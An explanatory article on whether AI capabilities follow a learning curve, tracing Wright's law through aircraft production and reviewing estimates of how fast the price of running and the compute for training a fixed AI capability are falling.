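# Learning curves in AI: does a given capability get cheaper with accumulated effort, and do small teams benefit?

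## What is a learning curve, and what would it mean for AI to follow one?

A learning curve is the relation between a product's cost and its makers' accumulated experience. In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by about the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Solar panels are the usual modern example. Their price dropped by about a fifth with every doubling of the world's installed capacity, according to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*.

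Artificial intelligence (AI) seems suited to the same analysis, since many developers build broadly similar systems and can build on earlier ones. But it is much less clear in AI than in an aircraft factory what the product is, which of its costs matters, and what its makers are accumulating.

### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the founding observation about learning curves in 1936, in "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". He had begun the work in 1922, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967), a US Air Force thesis. Wright plotted the labour that went into each aircraft against the number built, and found that labour per aircraft fell 20% each time the number built doubled. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, explained to managers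 that the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth.

As a formula, Wright's law is

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) the cost of unit number x, and b a positive number that sets the steepness. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), wherever on the curve one starts. The percentage fall per doubling is therefore 1 − 2^(−b), and this is the learning rate. (Machine learning has an unrelated setting of the same name.) For a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. Ten doublings take output from 1 unit to 1,024 and multiply the cost by 0.8 ten times over, leaving about 11% of the first cost. Older writers name a curve by what remains after a doubling, so Hirschmann's "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%.

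Each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by the same percentage but takes twice as many units as the one before. The first doubling takes one more unit and the tenth takes 512. A factory with steady output will therefore see its costs drop fast and then hardly move, while a factory whose output grows by the same percentage each year will keep doubling its cumulative output at regular intervals. Our World in Data points out that a second pizza takes little extra work if you are already making the first, but that it is exceptional for the saving to persist at roughly the same rate. If both axes are logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line, which is much of its appeal to planners.

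Wright used the average labour per aircraft over all aircraft built so far. J. R. Crawford, using data from the Second World War, preferred the labour for each unit, which is what the formula above describes. After the first few units, the two lines run parallel on logarithmic scales, but unit labour is lower, at about 68% of the average when b is 0.32. Anyone comparing two learning curves has to check whether each one shows average or unit labour.

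Calling the learning curve a "law" overstates its regularity. Colasuonno notes that Wright's curve for total cost changed slope at units 100, 1,000 and 10,000. He also reports a test by the economist Armen Alchian, who used industry-wide curves to predict the labour needed for the first 1,000 aircraft of a type. The predictions were off by 25% on average. Curves that Alchian fitted to the manufacturer's own record were still off by 22%.

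The best-documented single case is probably the B-17 bomber. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* traces its production at Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle. The five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. Wright's law fits these data with b at 0.472, a learning rate of 27.9%, but it does not fit them especially well. The errors stay on one side of the line for long stretches, especially in 1944, and the hours per aircraft rose back to 21,357 that December as Boeing cut production. Wright's law does not allow for such a rise, because it has hours per aircraft falling as cumulative output grows, and cumulative output never shrinks.

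Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes a model by the economists Auerswald, Kauffman, Lobo and Shell that may explain why cost would follow a power of experience. In the model, a production process has 100 parts, each with a randomly drawn productivity. The firm changes one part at a time and keeps the changes that help. About half of all changes help early on, but few do later. If the parts are independent, the resulting curve doesn't match Wright's, but it looks quite like Wright's for much of the technology's life if every change to one part also randomly changes the productivity of four others.

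Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a learner meets situations one after another and masters them as they come up. Errors fall exponentially with experience when all situations are equally common, but as a power law when there is a long tail of rare ones. He concludes that very different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so we can infer very little about the mechanism from a straight line on a log-log plot.

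### What learning is easily mistaken for

Economies of scale are the effect most similar to learning, but they depend on how much a factory makes per day, whereas learning depends on how much it has ever made. In Adam Smith's pin factory, ten workers made 48,000 pins a day by dividing the work, though none of them could have made 20 alone. If nine of them left, the saving would disappear, whereas a factory that has learned should keep at least part of the gain when it shrinks. Mishina observes that Wright's reasons for falling costs match Smith's almost point for point. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts three explanations in Wright's article and finds that only one is unambiguously learning.

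Statistics alone can rarely separate the effect of the rate of output from that of the cumulative total, because the two usually rise together. Mishina instead looked at what happened inside one factory, Boeing's Plant No. 2. Boeing had equipped it to make 75 bombers a month, and 96% of the company's wartime investment there was in place by the end of 1942. At its peak, in March 1944, the plant delivered 362. The workforce had not become more skilled either, because the experienced men had enlisted or become supervisors, and most of those on the floor by then had held a factory job for only a year or two. The change was in the flow of work, with the time an aircraft spent in the building falling from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944.

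So the learning seems to have stayed with the organisation more than with individual workers. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) reports similar evidence from a car plant, where defects halved with each tenfold rise in cumulative output, a fall of about 19% per doubling. Clancy recounts that when a second group of workers started midway through the year, their defect rate on the first full day equalled that of the people who had been there from the beginning.

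Cheaper inputs can also be mistaken for learning. If aluminium gets cheaper, aeroplanes can get cheaper without their makers learning anything. Counting hours of labour avoids this problem. Counting money requires a correction for prices, as in the example by Hax (1982), whose curve shows cost after inflation. But a general price index does not correct for a fall in the price of one important input, such as computer chips for AI. Part of any fall in the cost of AI may therefore come from learning by chipmakers.

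The product can also change unannounced. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, reexamined records of the cargo ships that American yards built quickly during the Second World War. His estimates of learning changed once he accounted for investment in the yards, and some of the productivity gain came from reduced quality.

Costs can also follow a time trend, falling by a steady percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has this form. Mishina calls this learning by thinking, as opposed to learning by doing. Extra effort now makes the product cheaper sooner on a learning curve but not on a time trend, where a buyer may as well wait. The two look nearly identical whenever output grows at a steady rate.

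Despite these difficulties, the learning curve became a business doctrine. In 1968 the Boston Consulting Group asserted that all costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of experience, and go on falling without limit. Thompson, who quotes this claim in his 2012 article, accepts that the link between unit cost and cumulative output is among the best-documented regularities in economics. He thinks there is too little direct evidence to attribute that link to organisational learning and base strategic advice on it. It is tempting to make the same inference when AI costs fall as cumulative effort grows.

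### Three costs of the same capability

Most current AI systems are models, which are very large sets of numbers called parameters. A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters on example data until the outputs are good enough. Running the finished model to answer requests is a separate expense. Both training and running a model use compute, meaning arithmetic operations or the hardware that performs them. Language models read and write in tokens, fragments of text roughly the size of a short word, and sellers usually charge by the million tokens. A benchmark is a standard test with a score. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date and the developers who make them. Some developers keep their parameters private, and others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

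A learning curve requires a product that stays the same. The B-17 roughly met this condition once Boeing froze its basic design. Boeing had kept raising the plane's speed and altitude from the 1935 prototype to the D version, and Mishina draws his curve only for the 6,847 aircraft built after the freeze. AI developers have never kept a product fixed for long, so the nearest substitute is a fixed capability, meaning a stated level of performance such as a certain score on a named benchmark. One can then track the cost of that capability from the day a model first reaches it. The substitute is imperfect because two models with equal scores can differ in many ways the benchmark doesn't measure.

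Even then, "the cost" could mean any of three things. One is the cost of training a model that has the capability. This includes the compute for the final training run and, on a broader definition, staff, data and failed experiments. It can fall because compute gets cheaper or because better methods need less of it (a gain in algorithmic efficiency).

Another is the price of running such a model on the test, which is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. This price includes the seller's profit margin, so competition can lower it even when nobody's costs have changed.

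The cost of a completed piece of work is different again, because a customer also pays for failed attempts and for checking the results. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs k, and a share p of attempts succeed independently of one another, the average cost of one good result is (a + k)/p. In an invented example, an attempt costs $1, a person's time to check it costs $9, and half of attempts succeed, so a good result costs $20. Cutting the price of running the model by 90% lowers that only to $18.20, while raising the success rate to 80% at the original price lowers it to $12.50. A large fall in the price of tokens can therefore make little difference to the cost of a finished job. Training and running costs can even move in opposite directions, as when a developer spends more on training a small model so that it will be cheaper to run.

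All three describe catch-up progress, the falling cost of reproducing something that has already been done. The cost of advancing the frontier, or reaching a capability for the first time, may well be rising even as the cost of last year's capability falls sharply. In Wright's formula, the pioneer pays C(1). Later developers know at least that the capability is possible, and often know a good deal about how to achieve it.

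### What would count as experience

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that information technologies follow Wright's pattern closely, so there is a reasonable case for looking for it in AI. An aircraft factory's output can be measured in aircraft built, but AI has no obvious equivalent. One could count the models developers have trained, the compute they have used, the tokens they have served to customers, or their research effort. Suppose the cost of some capability halves over a period in which these four grow at different speeds. The figures below are again invented.

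| Measure of experience | Growth over the period | Doublings | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1.5 times | 0.58 | 69% |
| Models trained | 2 times | 1 | 50% |
| Compute used | 8 times | 3 | 21% |
| Tokens served | 64 times | 6 | 11% |

One fall in cost gives four learning rates. A learning rate for AI means nothing until one knows what is on the horizontal axis.

Choosing a measure of accumulated effort also means making an assumption about where improvement comes from. Counting tokens served makes sense if developers learn from customers' use, and counting models trained makes sense if they learn from what goes wrong in training. Counting research effort is closer to Mishina's idea of learning by thinking. The best way to make AI cheaper depends on which assumption is right, since serving more tokens would be wasted effort if the improvement came from research.

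Experience carried over from earlier products makes the counting even harder. The Stanford Research Institute proposed a version of the formula in which cost depends on B + x instead of x, where B is the number of units' worth of experience a maker brings from similar work. With a learning rate of 20% and B equal to 7, the first unit costs 51% of what it would cost a maker with no earlier experience. An AI developer who starts from published papers and someone else's open-weight model presumably has a large B, but nobody has a good way to measure it. According to a report Colasuonno cites, the institute stopped using the formula because B was too hard to estimate.

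Scaling laws describe how a model's errors fall as a power of the data, parameters and compute used to train it. Novikov writes that an engineer who relies on them is "using Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft", which is fair as a description of the mathematics. But a scaling law holds the method constant and gives the improvement from spending more on a bigger training run, whereas Wright's law, applied to AI, would describe how the cost of a fixed capability falls.

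### Four claims in one question

To ask whether AI has a learning curve from which small teams benefit is to ask about four claims at once:

1. The cost of a fixed capability falls.
2. Accumulated effort is what makes it fall.
3. The cost falls faster when developers share their know-how.
4. Small teams and individuals benefit.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. If chips got cheaper every year, costs would fall without any effort by AI developers. Effort could lower costs while each developer learned only from its own work, in which case sharing would add nothing. Plant No. 2 was roughly in that position. It helped two other manufacturers, Douglas and Vega, build the B-17, but Mishina finds no sign that it learned from them. Sharing could also lower costs faster for everyone while the gains went mainly to developers with the money to exploit them.

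Small teams could also benefit from price cuts that had nothing to do with effort or sharing. "Benefit" can mean either being better off than before or catching up with larger companies. A team that can now afford what only a very large company could afford two years ago is better off, but may be as far behind that company as before.

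## How fast is the price of using a given AI capability falling?

Since 2023, the price of reaching a given test score with an AI model has probably fallen about tenfold a year. Published estimates of the annual fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold, mostly because researchers have priced different things over different periods. Nearly all show a fall, which supports the first of the four claims above to the extent that prices reflect costs.

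### The cheapest way to reach a score

The most recent large estimate comes from "The plunging price of thought" by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in September 2026. It uses five benchmarks with data going back to 2023, listed in a Portuguese press account, Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Two test mathematics: a mock version of the AIME (a competition for American school students) and the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which are much harder. Two consist of game puzzles, including one on chess. The fifth, GPQA Diamond, has doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

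For each level of performance, Emberson and Roodman found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting both the number of tokens the model used and the price per token. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) calls this sort of measure "expenditure at fixed score" and notes that it is finite only for a model that can reach the score.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of using a given AI capability fell by an average of about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a factor of about 13 a year. Prices fell more slowly for the game puzzles, at 39–43% a quarter (a factor of 7–10 a year), and faster for mathematics, at 50–52% a quarter (a factor of 16–19 a year).

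Their main example is OpenAI's o3, which they date to January 31, 2025. It could answer 81.25% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, or 75% after adjusting for random guessing, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. This example is far from typical, since a price falling thirteenfold a year would drop only about 47-fold in 18 months.

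Prices fall fastest when a capability is new. Just after a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls 66% a quarter, a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. These are averages over the five benchmarks, and Pplware reports that the pattern appears in three of them. Roodman and Bye suggest, but did not test, that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Another reason may be that the first model to reach a score is usually a large one whose makers cared more about the score than about running costs, which leaves many easy savings. Under Wright's law, price declines would also slow if experience accumulated at a steady pace.

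Emberson and Roodman also compared AI with older technologies. DNA sequencing got cheaper by a factor of 1.84 a year between 2001 and 2025, computing by 1.51 between 1940 and 2001, lithium-ion batteries by 1.16 between 1991 and 2024, and household electricity in the United States by 1.05 between 1892 and 1973. Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing. They are comparing logarithms, so this means that AI prices fall about as far in one year as sequencing prices did in four. On the same scale, AI prices are falling six times faster than computing prices did and 18 times faster than battery prices did.

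The comparison is rather loose. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the data series for computing ends in 2001 and the one for electricity in 1973, while the AI prices before 2023 are extrapolations. The comparison also sets three years of a young industry against averages over several decades. Emberson and Roodman concede that batteries and electricity are probably more uniform products than "thought", which covers a changing mix of services. These yearly rates also can't be compared with the learning rate for solar panels.

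A buyer gets the thirteenfold fall in price only by switching to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears, and most customers don't do that. Emberson and Roodman warn against reading their figures as exact, because they have only three years of data and there are several reasonable ways to average it.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

A price can fall because computer chips get cheaper, sellers accept lower margins, or models need less computation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), of the MIT FutureTech research group, tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. The paper first appeared in November 2025 and was revised in March 2026.

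Gundlach and colleagues collected old token prices from the Internet Archive's copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They took the lowest price for each model at dates between April 2024 and November 2025. From Epoch's benchmark records, they got each model's score and the number of tokens it had used on the test. They then multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of running the model through the whole test. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software.

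They then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

Here t is time, and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point tends to be harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. If time is in years and the logarithm is natural, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

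Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier model beat on both score and price, because a buyer who cared only about that benchmark would have no reason to choose it. The models that remain form the price-performance frontier. The table shows the factor by which prices fell each year.

| Benchmark | Models on the price-performance frontier | 90% interval | All models | Open-weight models on the price-performance frontier |
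|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the main estimates as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price per year. The evidence for software is very weak because its interval extends below 1, which is consistent with prices having risen. They suspect that the fall is slower across all models because many developers had other goals, such as speed or abilities that these benchmarks don't measure.

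To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues turned to open-weight models. Rival companies can sell access to the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on the mock AIME. To account for cheaper hardware, they assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by that leaves 3.2 and 3.3, so they estimate that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3 a year.

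For GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold fall in price is then roughly the product of 1.43 for hardware, 3.2 for algorithms and 1.15 for competition. On the mock AIME, the gap between all models and open-weight ones is much wider, and the same calculation gives a factor of 2.5 for competition.

The figure for algorithms is a remainder, so it includes everything the other two factors miss, such as better training data and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The figure also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Across all open-weight models, not just those on the price-performance frontier, the price on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Dividing by the hardware factor leaves 0.85, which means no algorithmic gain. On the mock AIME, the same procedure leaves 1.9.

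The hardware correction may also be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Robi Rahman, whose title gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. That is a factor of 1.3, or a 23% fall in cost, and using it would raise the algorithmic share to about 3.5. They also compare their result with a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, and spread over two years it would be less than 1.8-fold per year. A factor of 3 seems reasonable for the models that offer the best value, but it is not a well-measured constant.

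### Why the estimates range so widely

Most earlier estimates measured the price per token. In 2024 the venture capital firm a16z found that this price fell tenfold each year for models at two levels of performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index for the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, which was $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. That is a fall of about 19-fold per year.

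Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price per token of reaching several performance milestones on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across all milestones, the yearly decline ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900. The fastest declines occurred in the most recent year of data, and the researchers were unsure whether they would last.

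Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculated the cost of a correct answer by dividing the average cost of an attempt by its chance of success. This is the previous section's measure without the cost of checking. For each problem they used the cheapest model, or a human expert if the expert cost less or no model could solve it. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were the cheapest way to get hard mathematics right despite their higher price per token. With the expert as a fallback, a problem from the 2024 AIME cost $14.01 on average using GPT-4o and $2.85 using OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

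Gundlach and colleagues quote two yearly price falls from that work, a factor of 24.5 on MATH 500 (a set of mathematics problems) and a factor of 3.2 on the 2024 AIME. The human fallback is probably one reason the AIME price fell more slowly, because a problem that no model can solve stays at the expert's price however cheap the models get.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports by far the slowest fall. Zhu built a price index like one a statistical agency might use, covering the whole market rather than only the cheapest model for each job. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks, then measured how token prices changed from month to month with capability held constant. Between January 2025 and July 2026, these adjusted prices fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

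The average posted price in Zhu's data rose slightly, but the index fell because the models on sale got better. It fell in steps when good, cheap models arrived, such as DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 and GPT-5 nano in September 2025. It did not fall measurably from January to July 2026.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman, as Roodman and Bye report it | test question at a fixed score, cheapest model | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
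| Gundlach and colleagues | whole test at a fixed score, models on the price-performance frontier | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12 |
| Cottier and colleagues, Epoch AI | token, at a fixed milestone | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Erol and colleagues | correct answer, cheapest model or human expert | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2 and 24.5 |
| Zhu | token at constant capability, all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

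Measuring the price per token overstates how fast a capability gets cheaper if newer models use more tokens. If the price per token drops tenfold but a model writes five times as many tokens per question, the price per question only halves. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their figures are lower than those of Cottier and colleagues. Their data also starts a year later, so it misses what may have been an unusually fast early period, and it includes almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

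But the unit can't explain why Zhu finds the slowest fall, because Zhu also counts tokens. Zhu's main index gives every listing equal weight, including models that hardly anyone uses. When Zhu instead weighted 56 models with public usage data for 2025 by the number of tokens customers bought, the estimated fall rose from a factor of about 7 a year to about 21. Those models come from a single marketplace in a single year, so this is only weak evidence that the prices buyers pay fall faster than the average listed price. Weighting by usage also leaves part of the gap unexplained, since the price of the cheapest listing among fairly capable models (those above the 75th percentile for January 2025) fell by a factor of only about 2.3 a year in the same data.

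The difficulty of a capability affects the measured rate of decline at least as much as the choice of unit. When Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA Diamond into bands of scores, the price fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. This may be the same pattern as the slowdown in the Epoch study, since models reached the highest scores most recently. Any average therefore depends on its mix of new and old capabilities.

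For a buyer who wants a particular level of performance and will switch models to get it cheaply, the best-supported estimate seems to be that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year.

### The best models and finished work

The price of the highest score rose even as the price of a fixed score fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model through each of their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, though this estimate rests on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. They attribute the increase to larger models and longer reasoning. If computation gets ten times cheaper but the next small improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its high setting on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

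Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond over time was associated with higher spending. When they held the price of running the test constant, scores among models on the price-performance frontier rose about half as fast. Spending mattered much less on the mock AIME, where a model costing $0.10 could match the score a $1 model had achieved three months earlier.

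The two trends are compatible because record scores are soon beaten. On these figures, last year's record score now costs between a fifth and a tenth of what it did then, while this year's record costs 3 to 18 times what last year's did then. A buyer who needs only last year's record score would therefore pay between 1/15 and 1/180 of the price of this year's. Epoch AI made a similar point in replying to the philosopher Toby Ord about the burden of running costs, which customers pay with every use. The cost of any given capability falls so quickly, it argued, that the burden may not last.

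Running costs were still very high for the strongest model in October 2026. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computing tasks, estimates costs from public list prices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $838 per task solved and Hunyuan hy4 cost $19, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the stronger model may be solving harder tasks. For every model in the comparison, at least 83% of the total cost came from tasks it never solved. Astra cost an average of $101 on a task that it solved and $664 on one that it didn't.

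Nobody has yet shown how the price of a completed task is changing. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported that it had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use was rising faster than token prices were falling. Even then, the evidence was weak. When Zhu estimated capability and price over seven-month windows, prices per task fell more slowly than prices per token, but over thirteen-month windows they fell faster. The seven-month estimate of the difference also had a very wide uncertainty interval. Zhu has since withdrawn the result, saying the data do not establish it.

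Mira, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, expects the price of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because that price includes retries and a person's time to approve the result. That seems likely for any job in which checking is much of the cost, but it remains a guess until someone collects prices for finished work.

### Tuning to the tests

All of these estimates use benchmark scores to decide when two models are equally good. If developers train models on a test's questions, or on very similar ones, a small, cheap model can get a score that overstates its general ability, and the price of that ability will seem to have fallen further than it has. a16z acknowledged this problem with MMLU in 2024, and Emberson and Roodman also raise it, calling it "benchmaxxing".

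Zhu has done the most to measure how much this could matter. The index uses ten older benchmarks to link the capability of early and recent models. Zhu checked whether models of equal estimated capability but different release years scored differently on these benchmarks, as they might if the newer models had seen the questions. Zhu could check nine of the ten and found such differences in six. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated capability gaps between them, and therefore the price index. The estimated yearly price decline shrank from 40% to 29%, with an interval that included no decline. Under another way of handling uncertainty about capability, it shrank from 59% to 32%.

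Between a third and somewhat over half of the measured fall in price, on a log scale, depended on the benchmarks suspected of contamination. Zhu doesn't treat this as proof of contamination, because models from different years may differ for other reasons.

Only a great deal of tuning could explain away the Epoch result. Even if tuning accounted for half of the logarithmic fall, which nobody has shown, prices would still be dropping by a factor of 3.6 a year. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* also concludes that tuning alone cannot account for the fall. The harder problem is that even without tuning, a score on chess puzzles or exam questions is weak evidence that a model can do a given customer's work.

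### Prices and costs

A learning curve tracks costs, but these figures are all prices. In another comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that part of the fall in price may be subsidy, because investors have been willing to cover AI companies' large losses. He expected the curve to be much flatter with those losses added back in.

Subsidies that stay the same size relative to costs lower the price of AI but don't make it fall faster. They could explain the trend only if they kept growing, and even a very large change in margins would explain only part of it. If sellers went from charging ten times their costs to charging a tenth of them over three years, that would account for a 100-fold fall in price. But a price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 2,200-fold in three years, so costs would still have fallen about 22-fold, or 2.8-fold a year.

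Profit margins could explain much more of a sudden drop. Gundlach and colleagues found an abrupt fall in the overall price of models scoring 40–60% on GPQA Diamond, but no similar drop among open-weight models. They suspect competition caused the fall. In August 2026 PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks.

Price cuts on existing models have played a small part in the longer trend. Zhu finds that these models' prices fell only about 7% a year. Most of the gain came from new models that did more for the same money, which looks more like technical progress than a growing subsidy. This is not conclusive, since a company can sell a new model at a loss from its first day.

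Prices for open-weight models are the best check available, because the companies that host them compete to sell the same product. Some hosts may be selling at a loss too, but this competition leaves them less room to charge a premium. Those prices fell by a factor of between 4 and 5 a year, which is therefore a safer guide to how fast the cost of running a fixed capability is falling than the Epoch study's factor of 13. Even the lower figure leaves out the cost of creating the capability, because a company can host an open-weight model without having paid to train it.

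## How fast is the cost of training a model to a given capability falling?

The compute needed to train a model to a given capability has probably fallen at least two- or threefold a year, and since 2023 it may have fallen tenfold a year or more. Chips have also become cheaper, so the dollar cost has fallen somewhat faster. But these estimates are even less certain than those for the price of running a model, because developers often keep their training compute secret. The cost of retraining one old model, OpenAI's GPT-2, has fallen only about 2.5-fold a year.

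### From compute to dollars

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a level of performance and track how quickly the least compute needed to reach it falls over time. If a new model reaches the same score as an old one with half the compute, its methods are twice as efficient. "Methods" here includes training data, since better data also reduces the compute needed to reach a score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead for this reason.

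Cheaper hardware doesn't affect this measure, so it has to come in separately. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) converts compute into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = F / (p · u · T)

F is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), and p is the peak number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware can perform. The share of that peak that training achieves is u, and T is the time, in seconds, before the developer replaces the hardware. Epoch assumed that u was 35% and T was two years.

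In an invented example, a chip costs $30,000 and can perform 10^15 operations per second. Over two years at 35% of its peak, it performs about 2.2 × 10^22 operations, or 7.4 × 10^17 per dollar. A training run of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP would then cost about $5.2 million. That covers only the hardware for the final run.

If u and T stay the same, the dollar cost falls each year by the gain in efficiency multiplied by the gain in p. Epoch estimated in January 2023 that p had doubled about every 2.5 years for graphics chips, a factor of 1.32 per year. At that rate, training would get about four times cheaper each year if efficiency tripled annually and about eight times cheaper if it rose sixfold, so most of the uncertainty is about efficiency.

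### Image recognition and text prediction

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known early measurement. They rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition model of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, falling by a factor of 1.7 per year. Moore's law would have given about an 11-fold gain over those seven years.

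*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found much faster progress in translation. A 2017 model matched a 2014 model at translating English to French with 61 times less compute, a factor of about 4 per year.

Ho and colleagues then estimated the rate for language models in general. They didn't retrain old models but fitted an equation to the published results of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on a standard collection of English text. Their measure of performance was the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. They started from a scaling law published in 2022:

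L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. The law holds methods constant, so Ho and colleagues added progress by making each parameter and each token count for more as time passes:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

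Here Y is the date, Y₀ a reference year, and α′ and β′ the yearly rates of improvement. The augmented scaling law puts these "effective" quantities in place of the real ones:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

A model trained with 2023 methods performs like a larger model trained on more data with 2013 methods. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate α′ + β′, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(α′ + β′) years.

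Their central estimate was a halving every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a factor of 2.7 per year (1.8 to 6.3). They tried about 90 versions of the equation, and pooling the ten best gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data widened the yearly interval to between 1.5 and 64 times.

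Taken literally, the trend implies that methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues note that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between two actual models. Such a large gain would be hard to observe because nobody in 2014 was training models with enormous amounts of compute. Still, the 22,000-fold estimate depends more on the equation than on any direct comparison.

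The estimate also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers refine the model to follow instructions or reason at length before answering.

### Do better developers train bigger models?

The augmented scaling law assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the assumption is false, and can bias the result because developers choose how much to train after seeing how good their methods are.

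Suppose a developer with excellent methods stops at a modest amount of data because its model is already the best, while a weaker rival uses far more data to keep up. The extra data then seems to have helped little, so the equation underestimates the value of data and attributes too much of the fall in losses to the passage of time. The bias is reversed if the developers with the best methods also use the most data.

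Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between quality of methods and amount of data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

The limited evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. In experiments that varied the amount of data and kept the methods fixed, the exponent β was about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. Because the rate is logarithmic, dividing it by nine would turn a 2.5-fold yearly saving in data into a saving of about 10%.

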